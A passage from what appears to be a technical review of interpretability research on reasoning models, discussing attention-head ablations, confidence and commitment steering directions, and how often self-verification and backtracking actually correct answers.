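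The intervention was less effective in the distilled Qwen-14B. With a 10% attention threshold, it fully succeeded in only 0.4% of cases and partly succeeded in 25%. Lowering the threshold to 5% gave 552 heads (29% of the model's total), which the scoring method reduced to 351. Removing either set of heads usually led to partial success. For example, the model labelled a correct attempt "(not 62)" and then wrote "Wait, 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

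Lee and colleagues take this recovery as a hint of a larger checking circuit. But in the original experiment, they switched the heads off only when the model was about to write its verdict. If they did the same here, the heads were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait", and the recovery may have used them. Keeping the heads off for the rest of the response would show whether the model can recover without them. Switching off nearly a fifth of a model's heads could also disrupt much more than checking.

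The recovery most resembles ordinary self-verification, since the model checked again although no format required it. Most free-form checks also lack a target in the prompt. In the first section's invented trace, the model recounts the multiples of 12 and compares the new count with an earlier one, so heads that compare numbers might take part. But to test the rule on the numbers up to 12, the model has to choose a smaller case and work it out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that checks which rely on general knowledge may work differently. Their result is best read as an account of the comparison step. The full process also includes deciding to check and deciding what to do about a mismatch.

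### Steering self-verification

Few experiments steer self-verification separately from backtracking. Fang and colleagues ran the most direct test in an R1-family model. Steering with their SAE features made the distilled Llama-8B check its conclusions more often, though the intervention was at the last layer. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) steers attention heads whose activations distinguish linear from non-linear reasoning, which is a broader contrast than checking versus not checking.

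*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model acts on its errors. The researchers inserted mistakes into reasoning traces and found that models sometimes still reached the correct answer without mentioning the mistake. They extracted a "critique vector" from the activations in these cases and report that steering with it controls error detection on several benchmarks and models. Inserting mistakes is a good design because the experimenter knows where each error is, and cue words can't explain the recovery when the model never mentions the mistake. The logit lens check is less useful because it shows which words the vector promotes, not how the model uses the vector.

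*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) steers verifiers, which are models that judge the steps of a solution they are given. It compares activations just before the verifier correctly rejects a step with those just before it wrongly accepts one, and uses the difference as a steering direction to adjust how strict the verifier is. This direction might also affect how a reasoning model judges its own steps, but a reasoning model, unlike a verifier, first has to start checking without being told to.

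Evaluating any of these directions requires looking at what the checks achieve as well as counting them. The rubric in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) separates checks that find an error and replace it with a correct result from those that confirm what was already right, miss an error or introduce a new one. The judge classifies each check by its outcome, even when the wording suggests something else. Applying this rubric to steered traces would show whether a vector adds useful checks or only more sentences such as "Let me recompute". Subtracting a direction that the model needs for checking should reduce the number of repaired errors, whereas subtracting one that only produces a habit of rechecking should remove the confirmations and leave the repairs.

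## A confidence direction that controls backtracking

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* investigates what determines whether a reasoning model stops after stating an answer or reconsiders it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen 3 32B and Olmo 3 32B Think how confident they were in their answers, then built a steering direction for each model from its replies, without using labelled examples of backtracking. Adding this direction makes the models stop sooner, and subtracting it makes them reconsider their answers more often. The researchers also counted proposed answers and measured trace length, so the evidence doesn't depend only on cue words. There is less evidence that the models use this direction without steering, especially for the distilled model.

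### Many proposals, usually one answer

An answer proposal is a sentence in a trace that states a candidate answer the model could stop at. "Therefore, the answer is 33" counts, but "Maybe it's 33" and "Let me make sure 33 is right" don't. Cheng and colleagues sampled four traces per problem on three math datasets (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice datasets (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

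| Model | Traces with one unique answer | Proposals in those traces | Proposals in all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 |

On average, about 87% of traces contain one unique answer, and the models propose an answer about eight times per trace. The paper's abstract gives eight as the average for single-answer traces, but the average for those is closer to six. Harder problems lead to more repetition in only some models. In single-answer traces, the distilled model proposes the answer less often on AIME than on GSM8K's school problems (4.7 times versus 6.2), but Qwen 3 and Olmo propose it more often on AIME (8.7 versus 7.0, and 9.7 versus 8.6).

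To find the proposals in a mathematics trace, the researchers first had an LLM judge list every answer value the model had put forward. They then tagged each sentence containing one of these values, and the judge picked out the tagged sentences that were proposals. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced the first step with a pattern search for option letters. They also checked by hand that the last proposal in each trace was included.

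They compared the judge with their own labels on 60 Olmo traces. On mathematics, 91% of the judge's selections were correct and the judge found 79% of the proposals, so the true counts are probably about 16% higher than the judge's. On multiple choice, the figures were 87% and 91%. But they used the same 60 traces to refine the judge's prompts, and none of the traces came from the distilled model.

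The counts also treat two consecutive sentences that state the same answer as two proposals, so some of the repetition is restatement rather than checking. They exclude traces that didn't reach a final answer within 32,768 tokens, which removes about 9% of the distilled model's traces. Those may include many in which the model kept changing its answer.

Cheng and colleagues use "backtracking" for any text that follows a non-final proposal. Since the answer rarely changes, much of this text is self-verification as defined in the first section.

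### Deriving the two directions

At each proposal, the researchers interrupted the trace and appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then read the probability $P(d)$ of each digit and took the average:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d).$$

For example, probabilities of 60% for 9, 30% for 8 and 10% for 5 give a stated confidence of 5.4 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 8.3. The confidence direction is the difference of means (high minus low confidence) at the last token of the appended words, computed from 100 proposals sampled from each side of the median. The directions from the five datasets had pairwise cosines of at least 0.85. Asking for a number from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", gave nearly the same ranking of proposals.

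For comparison, they built a commitment direction in the usual way, from the behaviour itself. They subtracted the mean activation at earlier proposals from the mean at final ones, taking each activation at the last token of the proposal, with no question appended.

### Each direction on the other's task

The researchers added and subtracted each direction at a single token, then measured stated confidence and the probability that the next word after a proposal is one of seven backtracking words, including "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In the distilled model, one of these words follows 62% of non-final proposals and 2% of final ones. The table shows how much each outcome differs between adding and subtracting a direction, on 500 test proposals.

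| Model | Direction | Gap in probability of a backtracking word | Gap in stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-32B | confidence | 0.744 | 6.089 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | commitment | 0.814 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 3 32B | confidence | 0.645 | 4.286 |
| Qwen 3 32B | commitment | 0.641 | 1.222 |
| Olmo 3 32B | confidence | 0.585 | 4.717 |
| Olmo 3 32B | commitment | 0.556 | 1.080 |

The confidence direction changes the probability of a backtracking word about as much as the commitment direction does, but the commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. In the distilled model, subtracting the confidence direction at final proposals raised the probability of a backtracking word by 0.485, so many traces that were about to end would have continued with a word like "Wait".

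The table shows only the best of five datasets for each direction, but the directions differ in how reliable they are across datasets. In the distilled model, subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability by between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever dataset it came from. The commitment direction derived from GSM8K lowered the probability slightly when subtracted and a lot when added, so it fails test 1.

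The two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 in the layers around the best one. The hand-labelled vectors for uncertainty and backtracking in the smaller distilled models were much more similar to each other. Some of the difference may come from reading the two directions at different tokens, because the activation after the appended question also prepares the model to output a digit.

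Perpendicular directions can still have the same effect. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for confidence, $a$, and another for readiness to stop, $b$. Suppose also that the score for "Wait" is $-(a + b)$, while the stated number depends only on $a$. Moving the same distance along either axis then changes the score for "Wait" equally, but only moving along the confidence axis changes the stated number. This reproduces the pattern in the table.

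The directions also promote different words when subtracted. According to the logit lens, subtracting the distilled model's commitment direction promotes "but" and "however" in English and Chinese, while subtracting its confidence direction promotes words such as "uncertain" and Chinese phrases for "not necessarily". Subtracting the confidence direction therefore doesn't directly promote the cue words, though it could still lead later layers to produce them.

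### Controls for position and probability

Stated confidence tends to rise through a trace, so a high-confidence group contains more late proposals. The direction might therefore represent only position in the trace. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the direction from groups matched on position. In the distilled model, this removed 92% of the difference in average position but only reduced the gap in the probability of a backtracking word from 0.744 to 0.695, so position explains little of the effect.

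Another direction, built from proposals where a backtracking word was likely and proposals where it was unlikely, had the largest effect on the probability of a backtracking word, as expected, with a gap of 0.945 in the distilled model. But it changed stated confidence by only 1.079 points, so it is not the same signal as the confidence direction.

These controls rule out two specific explanations, but test 2 remains unresolved because Cheng and colleagues report no experiment that steers with an unrelated direction or a random vector. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* found that noise alone increased "Wait", so disturbance could explain part of the rise when Cheng and colleagues subtract the confidence direction. Disturbance is less likely to explain the fall when they add it.

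### Fewer cue words, but not always an earlier stop

A backtracking word is only a loose proxy for the decision to continue, as one experiment shows. The researchers took non-final proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. They either steered the last token of the proposal or changed the text, for example by appending "Therefore, my final answer is" and the answer. The table gives changes in percentage points for the distilled model, from starting values of about 83% and 11%.

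| Change | Next word is a backtracking word | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the proposal with a confident one | −6.2 | +15.2 |
| Append a neutral proposal | −10.8 | +23.8 |
| Append a confident proposal | −31.0 | +44.2 |
| Steer with the confidence direction | −70.8 | +26.2 |

Steering reduced the probability of a backtracking word from 83% to 12%, but only about 37% of the traces ended soon afterwards. Appending a confident sentence had less than half the effect on the next word but ended more traces. The comparison is not quite fair, because steering was applied at only one token, while the appended sentence stays in the context for every later token. Still, it shows that the probability of "Wait" can fall sharply while the model continues reasoning.

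In the opposite setting, where the model was about to stop, full-strength steering prevented it from stopping more often than an uncertain sentence did.

### Steering the rest of the trace

The researchers then continued each trace from a proposal while steering every new token. They sampled four continuations at most of the steering strengths and compared them with unsteered continuations from the same point. The table covers non-final proposals at the strengths they judged best for each model.

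| Model | Direction | Strength | Change in tokens | Change in later proposals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-32B | confidence | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | confidence | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | commitment | +0.5 | −1,657 | −6.4 | −0.4 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | commitment | −0.1 | +3,193 | +4.7 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | confidence | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
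| Qwen 3 32B | confidence | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | confidence | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | confidence | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |

(The accuracy figures also include continuations from final proposals.)

The confidence direction passes test 1 in all three models, measured by proposals and tokens. Averaged over the models, adding the direction led to 4.2 fewer proposals and 1,323 fewer tokens, while subtracting it led to 4.8 more proposals and 2,511 more tokens. This is also good evidence on test 3, because an extra "Wait" does not by itself add a proposal or hundreds of tokens.

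These averages overstate the effect on a typical trace. The researchers sampled proposals rather than traces, so a trace with 20 proposals was far more likely to be included than one with three. This probably explains how steering could remove 4.4 proposals in a model that makes only 5.7 per trace.

The two directions also differ in how much text each extra proposal adds. In Olmo, subtracting the confidence direction added about 580 tokens per extra proposal, while subtracting the commitment direction added about 140 (1,342 tokens for 9.5 extra proposals). In Qwen 3, the figures were about 440 and 125. In these two models, subtracting the commitment direction seems to produce many quick restatements, while subtracting the confidence direction seems to produce longer stretches of work or filler between answers. The distilled model doesn't show this difference.

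In one example, the distilled model is given a GSM8K problem about the cost of a lunch. Without steering, it confidently gives the correct total of $155 and stops. Subtracting the confidence direction causes a real but unnecessary check. The model gives the same total, rereads how many banknotes and coins there were, concludes that it had counted correctly, and then writes "Wait, hold on".

The changes in accuracy were small partly because the researchers looked for strengths that kept accuracy nearly constant. In the distilled model, subtracting the confidence direction at −0.25 lowered accuracy by 7 points. In Qwen 3, a strength of −0.5 lowered it by 41 points, and many continuations reached the length limit without an answer. The direction therefore passes test 4 only within a narrow range of strengths, which differs between models.

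### Steering from the first token

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be, so Cheng and colleagues also added the confidence direction at a strength of 0.1 from the first token. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Distilled Qwen-32B | Qwen 3 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | −2.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| OMEGA-500 | about −5 | about +1 | about −2.5 |
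| GPQA Diamond | −1.3 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| GSM8K | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Average | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Average change in length | −20.0% | −8.4% | −15.2% |

Every model wrote less, with the largest reduction in the distilled model. Most changes in accuracy are within the noise. The clearest exception is the distilled model's loss of accuracy on OMEGA-500, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 7.8 points. Most of the losses are on the two harder mathematics sets, as expected from test 5 if some of the suppressed reconsidering was useful there.

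Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering cut the distilled model's average loss to 0.7 points and its saving to 10.4%. The researchers suggest that the delay protects early planning. But the average MMLU-Pro trace is shorter than 5,000 tokens, so steering never started in many cases. On AIME, the distilled model scored 58.3% with the delay and 60.8% without it, a difference of three responses out of 120.

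### Does the model use its confidence?

If confidence normally determines when a model stops, it should be higher at final proposals than at earlier ones, but the relationship is weak. Across all models, stated confidence has a rank correlation of 0.15 with whether a proposal is final, or 0.22 when proposals are compared within a trace. Because the outcome is yes-or-no, the highest possible correlation here is nearly 0.6 rather than 1. In traces that end in a wrong answer, the pooled correlation is almost zero.

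Stated confidence may be a poor measure of what the model represents. On the balanced test set, the activation's position along the confidence direction correlates better with stopping than stated confidence does, at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen 3, but the correlation is 0.00 in the distilled model. Like the backtracking vector from base Llama, the direction can be used to steer the distilled model but not to detect the behaviour.

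The distilled model's position along the direction does correlate with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46). The two results are compatible, because 38% of its non-final proposals are not followed by such a word. In this model, the direction may track whether "Wait" comes next more closely than whether the trace is about to end. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which the other two models received, may strengthen the link to stopping. That fits the concern that distilled models learn R1's wording without all the reasoning behind it, but a comparison of three models from different training pipelines isn't enough to establish it.

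Research on a simpler decision, whether to answer a question, supports a causal role for confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B on questions it could decline to answer. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. But they built the direction from the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining, so this effect is less surprising than the transfer from stated confidence to backtracking.

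Confidence is probably only one of the things that end a trace. The reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer while writing that they have already spent a long time on the problem. An experimenter could test how much stopping depends on confidence by holding each activation's component along the confidence direction at its average value and checking whether the models still stop at the same proposed answers.

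### How much useful work repeated checks do

The researchers also looked at proposals where the outcome was genuinely open. Some were wrong, but the model had found the right answer elsewhere in that trace or in another trace on the same problem. Others were right, but another trace had ended in a wrong answer. Adding up the three models gives these results:

| Steering with the confidence direction | Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals lost |
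|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 136 of 744 (18%) | 73 of 652 (11%) |
| None | 121 of 744 (16%) | 58 of 652 (9%) |
| Added | 97 of 744 (13%) | 45 of 652 (7%) |

Lower confidence makes the models correct more mistakes but also abandon more right answers. This is the result expected in test 5 if the direction controls reconsidering, and it explains why average accuracy hardly changes. The differences are small, though. The fall from 16% to 13% would be less than two standard errors even if all continuations were independent, and continuations from the same proposal are not independent.

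Other counts also suggest that most checks change nothing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared each candidate answer with the next in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including R1-0528 and two distilled R1 models. The answer stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and a wrong answer became right usually less than 2% of the time. The text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* classes about 85 to 95% of rechecks as confirming earlier work, and finds that rechecks make up a larger share of reflection on easier problems.

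Checks rarely correct an answer partly because the model is often already right. If 80 of 100 checks follow a correct answer, only the other 20 can correct anything, so two corrections are a success rate of 10%, not 2%. Models also check wrong answers. *APR* (2026) finds that a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model keeps writing redundant text after its answer has settled, even when that answer is wrong. More checking of the same kind would probably not have helped in those cases.

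An experimenter can alter a single verification step and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives an example from Nemotron3-Nano in which disturbing a verification step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a billion. The step had no measurable influence on that answer, though there is little room for influence when a model is already almost certain.

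Checks during the reasoning seem more useful than checks after the model has proposed an answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when a model went back and explicitly corrected steps, the share that were right rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely to lead to the correct final answer. Counts that start at the first proposed answer leave out these corrections.

Stopping as soon as the answer seems settled can therefore lower accuracy. In *CALM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made the distilled Qwen-7B give a trial answer in the middle of its reasoning. Stopping when consecutive trial answers agreed reduced its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 56.4% to 46.0%. This drop doesn't measure the value of checking, because the model may still have been working out its first answer, but it does show that trial answers can agree before the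 model has reached the right one. Letting the model continue but suppressing "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" saved about 20% of the remaining tokens and kept accuracy close to the original, which suggests that the model can often finish without these words.

*VERS* steers Qwen3-1.7B towards continuing the solution at the end of each paragraph, where the model might otherwise start a check. On GSM8K this reduced token use by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 points, but on harder competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested. For 43% of the paragraphs that open with doubt, the model would have given the right answer if forced to answer just before the paragraph, and in 97% of those cases the check left that answer unchanged.

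A classifier in the same work predicted fairly well whether a useful check was about to begin (AUC 0.84), but neither of two attempts to steer selectively improved the trade-off between accuracy and length. The confidence direction has a similar limitation, because adding it suppresses both the checks that would have fixed a mistake and those that would only have repeated the answer.
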